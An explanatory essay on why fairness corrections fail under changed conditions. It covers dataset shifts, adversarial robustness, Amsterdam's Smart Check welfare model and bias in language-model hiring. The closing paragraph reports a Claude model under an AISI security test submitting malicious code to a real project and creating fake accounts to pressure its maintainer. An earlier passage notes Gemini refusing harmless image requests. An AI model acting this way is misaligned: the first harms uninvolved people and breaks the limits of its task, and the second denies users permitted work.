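Even small differences between datasets can turn a practice that reduces unfairness into one that increases it. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight common practices on slightly altered versions of real datasets. They first inferred which variables influence which, a question that data alone often can't settle. In American census data, for example, sex might affect occupation, or occupation might affect how sex appears in the records. They then generated new data under each assumption. Under one, leaving working hours and marital status out of the model increased the gap in true positive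 rates between men and women by 15 points. Under the other, every omission they tried reduced the gap, by up to 13 points. Two well-known corrections that adjust a finished model's decisions gave inconsistent results in most tests, while the effects of changing a logistic regression model's settings were more stable.

### When a group is small

A correction can also fail when conditions stay the same, if the gap it removed was only chance variation in the test sample. Suppose the city checks its model on 1,000 applicants, 900 from a majority and 100 from a minority, and 80% of each group are eligible. In the long run, the model wrongly flags 10% of eligible people in both groups. In this sample, the measured rate will usually fall between about 8% and 12% for the 720 eligible majority applicants, but between about 3% and 17% for the 80 eligible minority applicants.

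The city would see a gap of more than 5 points about one time in six, even though no gap exists. If it then changed the minority's cutoff to close this gap, it would create a real one. Halving the uncertainty about the minority would take four times as many people from that group.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, show that fairness measurements can be unstable on standard research datasets. They drew 1,000 records, trained a model and measured its fairness, and repeated this 10,000 times. They also trained a single model and measured its fairness on many different samples of 1,000 records. The results varied widely in both cases. In the second, the model never changed, so all the variation came from which people were in the sample.

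### When someone manipulates the inputs

Advisers who coach applicants to avoid a flag are manipulating the benefit model's inputs. In image recognition, an attacker can change a model's output by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice. Developers often defend against this with adversarial training, in which they alter each example so that the current model errs and then train the model to get the altered example right.

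Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that adversarial training helps some categories much more than others. They used a standard set of small photographs, with the same number in each of ten categories. An ordinary model misclassified 11.3% of cats and 1.8% of cars, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 34.8% of cats and 6.1% of cars. Adversarial training therefore reduced accuracy more for cats than for cars, and it also protected cats less. Under attack, the ordinary model misclassified every picture, and the adversarially trained one misclassified 82.7% of cats and 34.3% of cars.

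A simple example shows why. Suppose a model gives each picture a score and calls it a car if the score is below a boundary and a cat otherwise. Cars' scores average −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and cats' scores average +2 with a standard deviation of 2. There are as many cars as cats, and an attacker can move any score by 1 in either direction. The table compares three boundaries.

| Aim of the boundary | Position | Cars misclassified | Cats misclassified | Average error under attack |
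|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest ordinary errors | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.3% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 23.0% |
| Equal error rates | −0.67 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 28.6% |

An attack pushes the cars' scores up and the cats' scores down, so they overlap more. Because the cars are packed more tightly, the model makes fewer errors overall by classifying more of the overlap as cars. The most robust boundary therefore moves toward the cats, and the gap in ordinary error rates grows from 7 points to almost 18. Xu and colleagues proved that adversarial training has this effect when one category is more spread out than the other in this way.

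Equalizing the error rates moves the boundary in the opposite direction, into the tight cluster of cars. More pictures then lie close enough to the boundary for a small change to push them across. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proved this for similar data and tested it on larger models, including some that sorted photos of faces by ethnicity or age. Fairness constraints increased the rate of boundary errors, which are correct answers that a small change can overturn, by up to 9%. Tran and colleagues reduced the problem by capping how much any single mistake counts in training, so that a few extreme cases can't pull the boundary as far.

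These results are weaker evidence about groups of people, because the "groups" in Xu and colleagues' experiments are categories of pictures, and the proofs by Tran and colleagues assume that the group is also the label. In the benefit model, that would mean comparing eligible people with ineligible people instead of group A with group B. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) still found the pattern among pictures. It evaluated 22 models built to resist attack, and the more robust ones tended to have larger differences between categories. On the photographs that Xu and colleagues had used, cats were the most vulnerable category in 76% of the models.

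### Robustness within a fairness budget

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tested robustness and fairness together for men and women. Their models used 45,222 American census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, without sex as an input. The simulated attacks changed six numerical fields, including age, working hours and capital gains.

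Rivas and Frank compared ordinary training with adversarial training, then added a fairness budget, which limits the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else. The gap in the table is the difference between the percentages of men and women the model predicted to be high earners. All figures are for the strongest attack.

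| Training | Logistic regression: balanced accuracy | Logistic regression: gap | Neural network: balanced accuracy | Neural network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1% | 23.9 points | 62.8% | 24.2 points |
| Adversarial | 71.9% | 19.2 points | 74.2% | 18.9 points |
| Adversarial with a budget | 67.3% | 9.2 points | 71.1% | 9.6 points |

Adversarial training prevented most of the extra unfairness that the attack caused, but it hardly changed the gap that existed without an attack, which was about 19 points after ordinary training and about 18 after adversarial training. The budget halved the gap but lowered balanced accuracy by 3 to 5 points, and both models still withstood the attack better than after ordinary training. The loss of accuracy looks larger on unaltered records, where logistic regression had a balanced accuracy of 76.5% after ordinary training and 69.1% after adversarial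 training with the budget.

The gap narrowed mostly through leveling down. For logistic regression on unaltered records, the budget lowered the share of men predicted to be high earners by 8.4 percentage points and raised the share of women by only 1 point.

Tighter budgets reversed another inequality. Under the strongest attack, logistic regression with the loosest budget correctly identified high-earning men about 10 points more often than high-earning women. With the tightest budget, it correctly identified high-earning women about 20 points more often than men. A team monitoring only the gap in the table would have missed this reversal, because that gap shrank steadily as the budget tightened.

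This study used one dataset and repeated each experiment three times. It also didn't test a fairness budget with ordinary training, so it can't show how much of the trade-off comes from combining the two aims. It does show that robustness and one measure of fairness can improve together. This is compatible with Tran and colleagues' proof that the most robust decision boundary and the fairest one differ for certain data, because an ordinary model may be far from both.

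Attackers can also target fairness. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) explains that when several organizations train a model together, one of them can make it less fair while its accuracy still looks normal. A defense that checks only accuracy will therefore miss the attack.

### Is fairness more fragile than accuracy?

Any property that developers tune on one dataset, including accuracy, can get worse on another. If the base rates in the original benefit model fell to 10% in both groups, its overall accuracy would drop from 78% to 75% while its false positive rates stayed the same. In this case, a fairness criterion based on error rates would be more stable than accuracy.

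The chest X-ray study is the best evidence that fairness can be more fragile than performance. For every combination of diagnosis and grouping, models that performed well in Boston also tended to perform well elsewhere, whereas fairness carried over only sometimes. But this finding is about how models rank against each other, so the best model in Boston may still be the best in Hanoi even if every model performs worse there.

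Gaps between groups are likely to be less stable than averages for two reasons. First, a gap changes whenever a shift affects the groups differently, while an average can stay the same if one group's results improve and another's decline. When Yang and colleagues moved a model from Stanford to Boston, the percentage of sick women it declared healthy rose by 3.9 points, compared with 0.8 points for men, and the gap grew from almost zero to about 3 points. Second, a gap depends on two measurements, and the one for the smaller group is often very uncertain.

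A third reason is that a correction reduces the gap to nearly zero on the data developers have, so almost any change in conditions will widen it. The same applies to anything developers optimize, such as a model's accuracy when they fit it too closely to its training data.

Corrections don't always fail. In Johnson County's mental health program, the corrected cutoffs still worked in a later period. The program stayed in the same county and served the same purpose, while the medical models were used at other hospitals or on patients with different illnesses.

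### What guarantees cover and what they cost

No method can guarantee fairness under every change, so each must limit the changes it covers. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, offer a guarantee for changes in the mix of groups. If a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of another, the overall selection rate will fall from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. The rate stays constant only if the model selects both groups equally often. Taturyan and colleagues train models to keep this rate nearly constant for any mix, so developers don't need to know in advance the mix in the city that will use the model. But the guarantee for selection rates assumes that the data within each group, including the base rate, stay the same, so it wouldn't have protected the city whose base rates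 fell to 7%.

Ehyaei and colleagues cover a different kind of change. They consider every dataset within a certain distance of the original, where distance is roughly how far the records would have to move to turn one dataset into the other. They then calculate the largest gap the model could have on any of these datasets. Someone has to choose the distance, and a larger one covers more changes but makes the standard harder to meet, which rules out more models and can leave the developers with a less accurate one. The method also treats each person's group and label as fixed, so it doesn't cover changes in base rates either.

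For those changes, Asiaee and Aryan propose a method that adapts the model after the shift. It estimates each group's new base rate from unlabeled data, updates the predicted probabilities and chooses new cutoffs that equalize flag rates. They tested it on census records they had resampled to change the base rates.

| New base rates in the two groups | Gap in flag rates without the method | Gap with the method | Accuracy without the method | Accuracy with the method |
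|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 14.9 points | 0.4 points | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| 15% and 40% | 18.9 points | 1.3 points | 84.6% | 82.1% |

The method requires data on each person's group membership and assumes that only the base rates have changed. Equalizing flag rates also reduces fairness by another measure. In the simulated data, it increased the gap in error rates from about 3 points to about 15. Much of the benefit came from choosing new cutoffs on current data. A simpler version that did this without updating the probabilities reduced the gap in flag rates from 10.6 points to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the full method.

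Schrouff and colleagues discuss guaranteeing that fairness carries over to new conditions by using only inputs whose relationship to the outcome stays stable enough. This can exclude too many inputs for the model to be useful. In the intensive care example, the general and cardiac units differed so much that no inputs would have been left. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, to find out what differs there. Developers could then retune the model for each hospital, but every hospital would need its own version and enough patients in each group to measure the errors.

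## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare model?

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), on recent applications from its residents before using it on real cases. It corrected the bias it found and tested the model again. The correction worked in those tests but not in a live pilot, and the city stopped the project in November 2023. Outsiders know a lot about how the model failed because officials gave journalists several versions of it and ran the journalists' tests on confidential data.

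### What the city wanted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send it to the city's investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the person's home unannounced, and the applicant may have to wait longer for the money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures in the Pulitzer Center article from Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy.

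The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the childcare benefits scandal became public. The model would take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems with a larger share of those investigated. They also wanted the model to outperform caseworkers and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that Smart Check would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

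### Fifteen features and a subjective label

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine," a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier applications for benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and postal codes.

Amsterdam trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the case had been "investigation-worthy." The city admitted that its staff interpreted this term subjectively. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a University of Amsterdam lab that the city consulted, warned that training on past cases would reproduce past bias.

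The past investigations also differed from the applications the model would screen. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than 50% of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy," while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened.

The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, but a flag did not lead directly to a rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a national list of government algorithms, one enforcement officer then checked whether the case was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department made the final decision. The city also planned to train staff not to trust the model too much.

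### What the Participation Council changed

In the fall of 2021, the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the council still opposed the project, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It gave three main reasons, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a city website:

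- Some of the variables, such as year of birth, were discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The team removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, and reduced the number of variables overall. It also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but it continued the project. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it. Amsterdam's elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work, and one member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council instead of asking it to decide.

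The city now presents Smart Check as an example of public participation. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, from openresearch.amsterdam, credits the Participation Council with "valuable input." The council's input on the variables was valuable, but its advice on whether to build the model at all had no effect at the time.

### Which errors to equalize

The city also had to decide what treating groups equally meant. It chose to equalize the false positive share, the percentage of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms people, so this harm should fall on the same share of people in every group. They rejected the false discovery rate, the percentage of flags that are wrong, because they thought it measured the model's efficiency and neglected its overall effect on vulnerable groups.

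The results that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model show how much depended on this choice.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

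The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but against Dutch applicants by the fourth, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes.

Dividing each group's false positive share in the table by its false positive rate gives the proportion of that group that did not need investigating, which is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. City staff judged the remaining 47% and 60% worth investigating. With base rates this far apart, no model that wrongly flags anyone could equalize all four measures.

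The criterion also affected how large the bias looked. The false positive share was 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, but the false positive rate was 70% higher. Even if the city had equalized the shares, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still have been about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. The true gap could have been even larger if staff were too quick to judge non-Dutch applicants worth investigating, because some of the flags counted as correct in the table would then have been mistakes.

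### Correcting the model

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman.

The city then measured its caseworkers' bias too. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Lighthouse Reports concluded that, overall, the original model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

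To correct the bias by nationality, the team used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose the training data contained 100 people with Western nationalities, of whom 40 were investigation-worthy, and 100 people with non-Western nationalities, of whom 60 were. (These numbers are invented, but the city adjusted its weights in the same directions.)

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
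|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

After reweighting, half of each group is investigation-worthy, so nationality no longer helps predict the label. Smart Check never used nationality as an input, but some of its features may have been more common among people with non-Western nationalities. Reweighting reduces the influence of such features to the extent that they predicted the label only because they indicated nationality.

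In tests, this largely worked. Applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities now had almost the same false positive share. The model also seemed better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look, with 20% higher accuracy in the city's internal tests.

But the team had not tried to correct the bias against men, which remained. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The original model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and reweighting widened this gap too, probably because it changed what the model learned from features that many parents share. The city didn't notice because its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children, and the journalists found the problem later.

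### The live pilot

The sources disagree about when the pilot began, but April 2023 is the most likely date. The Pulitzer Center article says officials had set the start for March. The city's announcement said the pilot would run from April to July, and its later account says it ran from April to August. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, which may be the period its data cover.

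The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, Smart Check. It was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it flagged more people than caseworkers had, and the cases it flagged were about as likely to be worth investigating as theirs. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

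According to the city's more favorable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The account gives no figures for these claims, whereas Lighthouse Reports published its code and the totals that the city had calculated for it. The journalists' version is therefore better supported, though their data had flaws. The city could not recreate its original split of cases into training and test sets, and its new figures for the reweighted model did not exactly match those in its earlier bias report.

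The comparison with caseworkers is also less direct than it sounds. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human also reviewed each application. Both accounts could be right if staff checked the model's results but did not screen the files independently.

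### What went wrong technically

Smart Check probably flagged too many people because about half of the cases it learned from were investigation-worthy, which made its scores too high for ordinary applicants. Suppose that only 7% of applicants needed investigating, and that the files of those who did and those who didn't resembled the files of the same groups in the training data. A score of 0.56 would then mean about a 9% chance that the case was investigation-worthy. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have had to raise the cutoff to about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cutoff was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

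No one has established why the bias reversed. A fall in base rates can make balanced false positive shares unequal between groups, but here it would probably have raised the share more for non-Dutch applicants, who had the higher base rate in the original model's results.

Reweighting may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. The reweighted model had treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally on the earlier applications, so something about the pilot must have been different. The gender bias also reversed, although the city had not reweighted for gender. In the pilot, the model was biased in the same direction as the city had found its caseworkers to be, but this could be a coincidence.

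Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, or women 22% more often. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, women would still be wrongly flagged 22% more often, but the chance would be only about one in thirty. The city may therefore have had good reason to call its bias analysis inconclusive, but an inconclusive analysis could not show that the model was fair.

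Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, decided to end the project instead, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

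### Objections to a model that works

With more time, the team might have solved several of these problems by raising the cutoff, running a larger pilot and checking the results for parents. These changes would not have answered the Participation Council, which objected to using this kind of profiling on welfare applicants at all.

The council's argument about proportionality is partly open to challenge. Its 3% figure concerned fraud, but Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. The model used information the city already had, and caseworkers were reading every application anyway. But holding someone's data for one purpose does not by itself justify using it for another, and better predictions would not settle whether this use was justified. De Koning thought the council would never have approved the model, because its members were too emotional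 about the benefit system and feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, described more practical concerns. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the duty to report every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust of the people they serve.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, made both technical and ethical objections. He warned that reweighting by migration background would not guarantee fairness to people who belong to several groups at once. The model might still discriminate against migrant women, for example, and if the city fixed that, against migrant women in certain postal codes. To test for such biases, the city would have to compare ever smaller groups, and a pilot of 1,600 people was already small for comparing men with women.

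De Zwart objected on ethical grounds that the city had no right to judge people by predictions from past behavior. In early November 2023, he formally advised the city to stop. He argued that the model would always risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful or necessary enough to justify that risk. The pilot's results support his point about usefulness, but his ethical objection would apply even to an accurate model with equal error rates. He asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

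The same disagreement continues in Dutch national politics. Amnesty International wants governments banned from using risk-profiling algorithms, and wants public bodies to stop using them now, without waiting for a law (Van Trigt, 2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organization that has reviewed such systems for government ministries, would allow them for welfare under strict conditions.

Hilde Weerts, who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, takes a position between these two. She told Cursor that she partly agrees with Amnesty but thinks profiling should be possible in some cases if an organization does it really well. Her report concludes that fairness methods can measure a difference between groups but can't determine whether it is justified or which population to use for the comparison. Amsterdam faced both problems. When it chose between the false positive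 share and the false positive rate, it was choosing whether to compare all applicants or only those who had done nothing wrong. Weerts also doubts that profiling is efficient once an organization has paid for all the experts it needs, and suggests that preventing fraud might be a better use of the money.

### Back to the caseworkers

When Amsterdam ended the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whom it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check and has since left the city, finds this hard to accept, arguing that going back was also a decision and that many of de Zwart's concerns about overlapping biases apply to caseworkers too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who has audited algorithms for companies and local governments, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. He points out that the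 city never tried to correct its caseworkers' bias systematically.

They are right about the inconsistency. Groot Wassink stopped the model because the city could not be sure that it didn't discriminate, and the caseworkers had already failed that test. But the inconsistency is a better argument for reforming the caseworkers' screening than for keeping Smart Check. In the pilot, the model was no better than the caseworkers at finding problems, flagged more people, and was biased against the same groups.

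The model's opponents did not defend the old system either. When the reporters asked van der Vliet about discrimination by caseworkers, she said her group had always maintained that it existed. IJmker wondered whether the city would have done better to spend the money on hiring people to contact residents personally. She also worried that the city's many protocols had let it avoid political questions, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias.

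Bodaar says that Amsterdam will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times. The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but does not include the pilot's results. The entry still describes the model as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate, and as treating most groups more equally.

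## Do language models trained to be fair stay fair?

Smart Check had one task, so Amsterdam could at least test its correction on the same kind of application the model would later screen. Developers of large language models don't know what tasks customers will give their models, so they try to teach the models general norms, such as treating people equally whatever their race or gender. In hiring experiments, models that follow this norm in a simple test often break it when the prompt looks more like one a real employer would write.

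### How norms enter a model

A base model learns whatever associations between names, jobs and groups its training text contains. In post-training, developers reward answers they prefer. This makes similar answers more likely, but it doesn't install a rule that the developers can read or check. The model may learn something broader than they intended, or something narrower, such as avoiding insults about a group while still letting group membership affect its decisions.

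A company that uses the model can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model processes before each request. An employer might write that race and gender must not affect hiring decisions. But the model generates its answer from the whole text, including the job description and the résumé, and other sentences can weaken the instruction's effect.

Engineers with access to a model's internals can also edit its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. If a pattern in these numbers corresponds to race, the engineers can neutralize it while the model runs. This works in a new setting only if the same pattern still carries the information about race there. An employer that pays to use a company's model over the internet usually can't make such edits.

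Like fairness corrections in simpler models, each method can fail when it is used on cases that differ from those it was tuned on.

### Google's image generator

In early 2024, Google's Gemini app began generating images of people, and Google paused the feature about three weeks later. According to *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a statement by a Google senior vice president, the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity.

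But the tuning didn't account for requests where showing a range of people was wrong, such as those that specified a particular historical setting. Some of the images were inaccurate or offensive. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Google's aim was defensible, and the tuning would probably have passed a test that used only general requests like the one for football players. But variety is appropriate only for some requests, and the tuning also affected requests it was not meant for. Raghavan doesn't specify whether Google had changed the model itself or the instructions around it, so it is unclear from this case which method was at fault.

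### What post-training does to hiring decisions

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, measured how post-training changes models' choices between job candidates. They created fictitious candidates for 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. They used government data to give the candidates realistic education, experience and skills. Each résumé had eight versions, which explicitly described the candidate as male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates.

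The study covered 20 post-trained models and 9 base models. The researchers compared 10 post-trained models with their base versions to isolate the effect of post-training. The table shows how much more or less often the models chose each group than otherwise identical candidates. The human figures compare rates of positive responses and come from an earlier analysis of 169 experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers.

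| Group | Base models | Same models after post-training | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black candidates, compared with white | +2% | +10% | −32% |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | −3% | −8% | −41% |

(The model figures are approximate and follow from the changes that Wang and colleagues report. Across all 20 post-trained models, the averages were +13%, +9% and −6%.)

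An advantage of 13% means a model choosing between a man and a woman with identical qualifications picks the woman about 53 times in 100. This advantage helps a candidate about as much as one more year of education. All 20 post-trained models favored women, and 18 favored Black candidates. The effect of disability varied more across models.

Post-training also made the models much more responsive to qualifications, increasing the weight on each one to between 3.4 and 4.5 times its previous value. The base models had chosen almost at random, so neither merit nor prejudice could affect the result much. Some increase in the demographic effects might therefore simply reflect the models' greater use of the résumés.

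This can't explain all of the increase for women and Black candidates, because their advantages grew about fivefold, more than the weight on any qualification did. The penalty for disabled candidates grew about two and a half times, less than any qualification weight did. So despite the larger penalty, a disabled candidate would need less additional education to make up for it than before.

The comparison with human employers depends partly on which experiments one uses. The 32% penalty for Black applicants is an average across many studies, some of them outside the United States. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues at large American companies, the penalty was only about 9%. Wang and colleagues also cite an American study in which applicants who disclosed a disability received 26% fewer expressions of interest, compared with 41% in the broader analysis. Even against these smaller penalties,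 the models still favor Black candidates and penalize disabled candidates less than human employers do.

Even people who support preferences for disadvantaged groups could object to how the advantage for Black candidates arose. Someone could defend it as compensation for discrimination elsewhere, but nobody appears to have decided on such a policy or its size, and an employer using these models might not know it was applying one. The policy would also be odd, because it would give no compensation to disabled applicants, the group that human employers penalize most.

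### An explanation from the training data

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the data used to post-train Olmo-3, the only model family in their study whose training data is fully open. They searched 110,295 examples from the safety portion of the data. Gender appeared in 5.8% of them, race in 5.1% and disability in 4.6%.

The differences were larger in examples about how people perceive or treat a group, where disability appeared 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. Among examples that advocated a group's equal standing, disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. The researchers also measured how post-training changed the effect of each trait inside the model. After post-training, describing a candidate as female or Black moved the model further toward choosing that person by the final layer than it did in the base version, while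 describing the candidate as disabled moved it slightly away.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. It covers only three groups in one dataset, and the researchers didn't retrain the model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty shrank. The amount of data also doesn't predict every result. Race appeared in more of the examples about treatment and equality than gender did, yet across the ten pairs of models, post-training increased women's advantage more than Black candidates'.

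A norm of equal treatment may also be harder to apply to disability. Wang and colleagues point out that American disability law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, whereas norms about race and gender mostly require that the trait make no difference. Training a model to ignore group membership does not teach it when a disability calls for different treatment.

### Instructions that stop working

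An employer worried about these preferences can tell the model not to have them, and earlier studies found that this worked. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether it still worked when the prompt contained more of what a real employer might include.

The researchers gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest that the candidate was Black or white, and male or female. They asked the models whether the employer should interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another prohibited both discriminating against disadvantaged groups and favoring them. The researchers measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups with identical résumés.

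In the simple version, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With the text from Meta's page, Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the study's main results, gaps reached 12 points and always favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

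The effect of any one change was hard to predict. When the researchers asked the three commercial models to write a short explanation before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when they also told the models that the employer would accept only roughly the top 10% of candidates. (For this test they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older version, because the newer one rejected almost everyone.) An employer that tested its prompt and then became more selective could therefore bring back a bias it had good reason to think was gone.

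Karvonen and Marks tested whether the language about diversity from Meta's careers page caused the bias, since a model might have interpreted it as a request to favor certain groups. The gaps were of similar size without those passages, and the bias also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

Fairness instructions have failed outside American hiring too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models with Japanese prompts and résumés in a standard Japanese format. The models favored women, even when instructed to be fair. The study concludes that a correction is unlikely to work if the model can still infer gender from the name.

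Removing names may not be enough, however. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés from Singapore that had no names but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models could identify a candidate's ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details. Languages were enough to identify ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped identify gender. Karvonen and Marks similarly found that models favored otherwise anonymous candidates who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black university.

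### Explanations that don't reveal the bias

A recruiter may not be able to tell from a model's written reasoning that race affected the result. Karvonen and Marks checked the explanations from tests in which models had shown significant bias. They searched for relevant words and had another model review the text, but found no explanation that mentioned race or gender.

They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length before answering, more closely. In one test, its interview recommendation rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. Changing the demographic details reversed its decision on 63 résumés, and those details again never appeared in its reasoning.

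One of these résumés described about 20 years of technical work, mostly in the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview and wrote that the candidate's core skills were transferable. When the name was Todd Baker, it treated the lack of recent experience at technology companies as a reason for rejection. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, so a recruiter who saw only one could not tell that a different name would have changed the decision.

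Asking a model to explain its decision can change the decision, even if the explanation doesn't reveal the bias. Tan and colleagues tested this by having models judge résumés with and without a two- or three-sentence rationale. In one task, the model compared a résumé containing cultural details with an otherwise identical one without them. The difference in win rates between the most and least favored groups averaged 6.5 points without a rationale and 7.2 with one. In another task, the model scored each résumé separately, and the gap in how often each group got the top score for a job rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points. Some models became fairer and others less fair, and none of the overall changes was statistically significant. The results give employers no reason to rely on rationales to reduce bias, though they don't show that rationales generally increase it.

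Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, got a similar result with older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Neither asking the models for reasons nor adding a statement about diversity and fairness consistently reduced bias. Asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire candidates overall, so an employer that added this request to improve fairness could reject many more people.

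### What a model answers and what it does

A model's answer to a direct question about right and wrong may also fail to predict its behavior. For example, in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was running on it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

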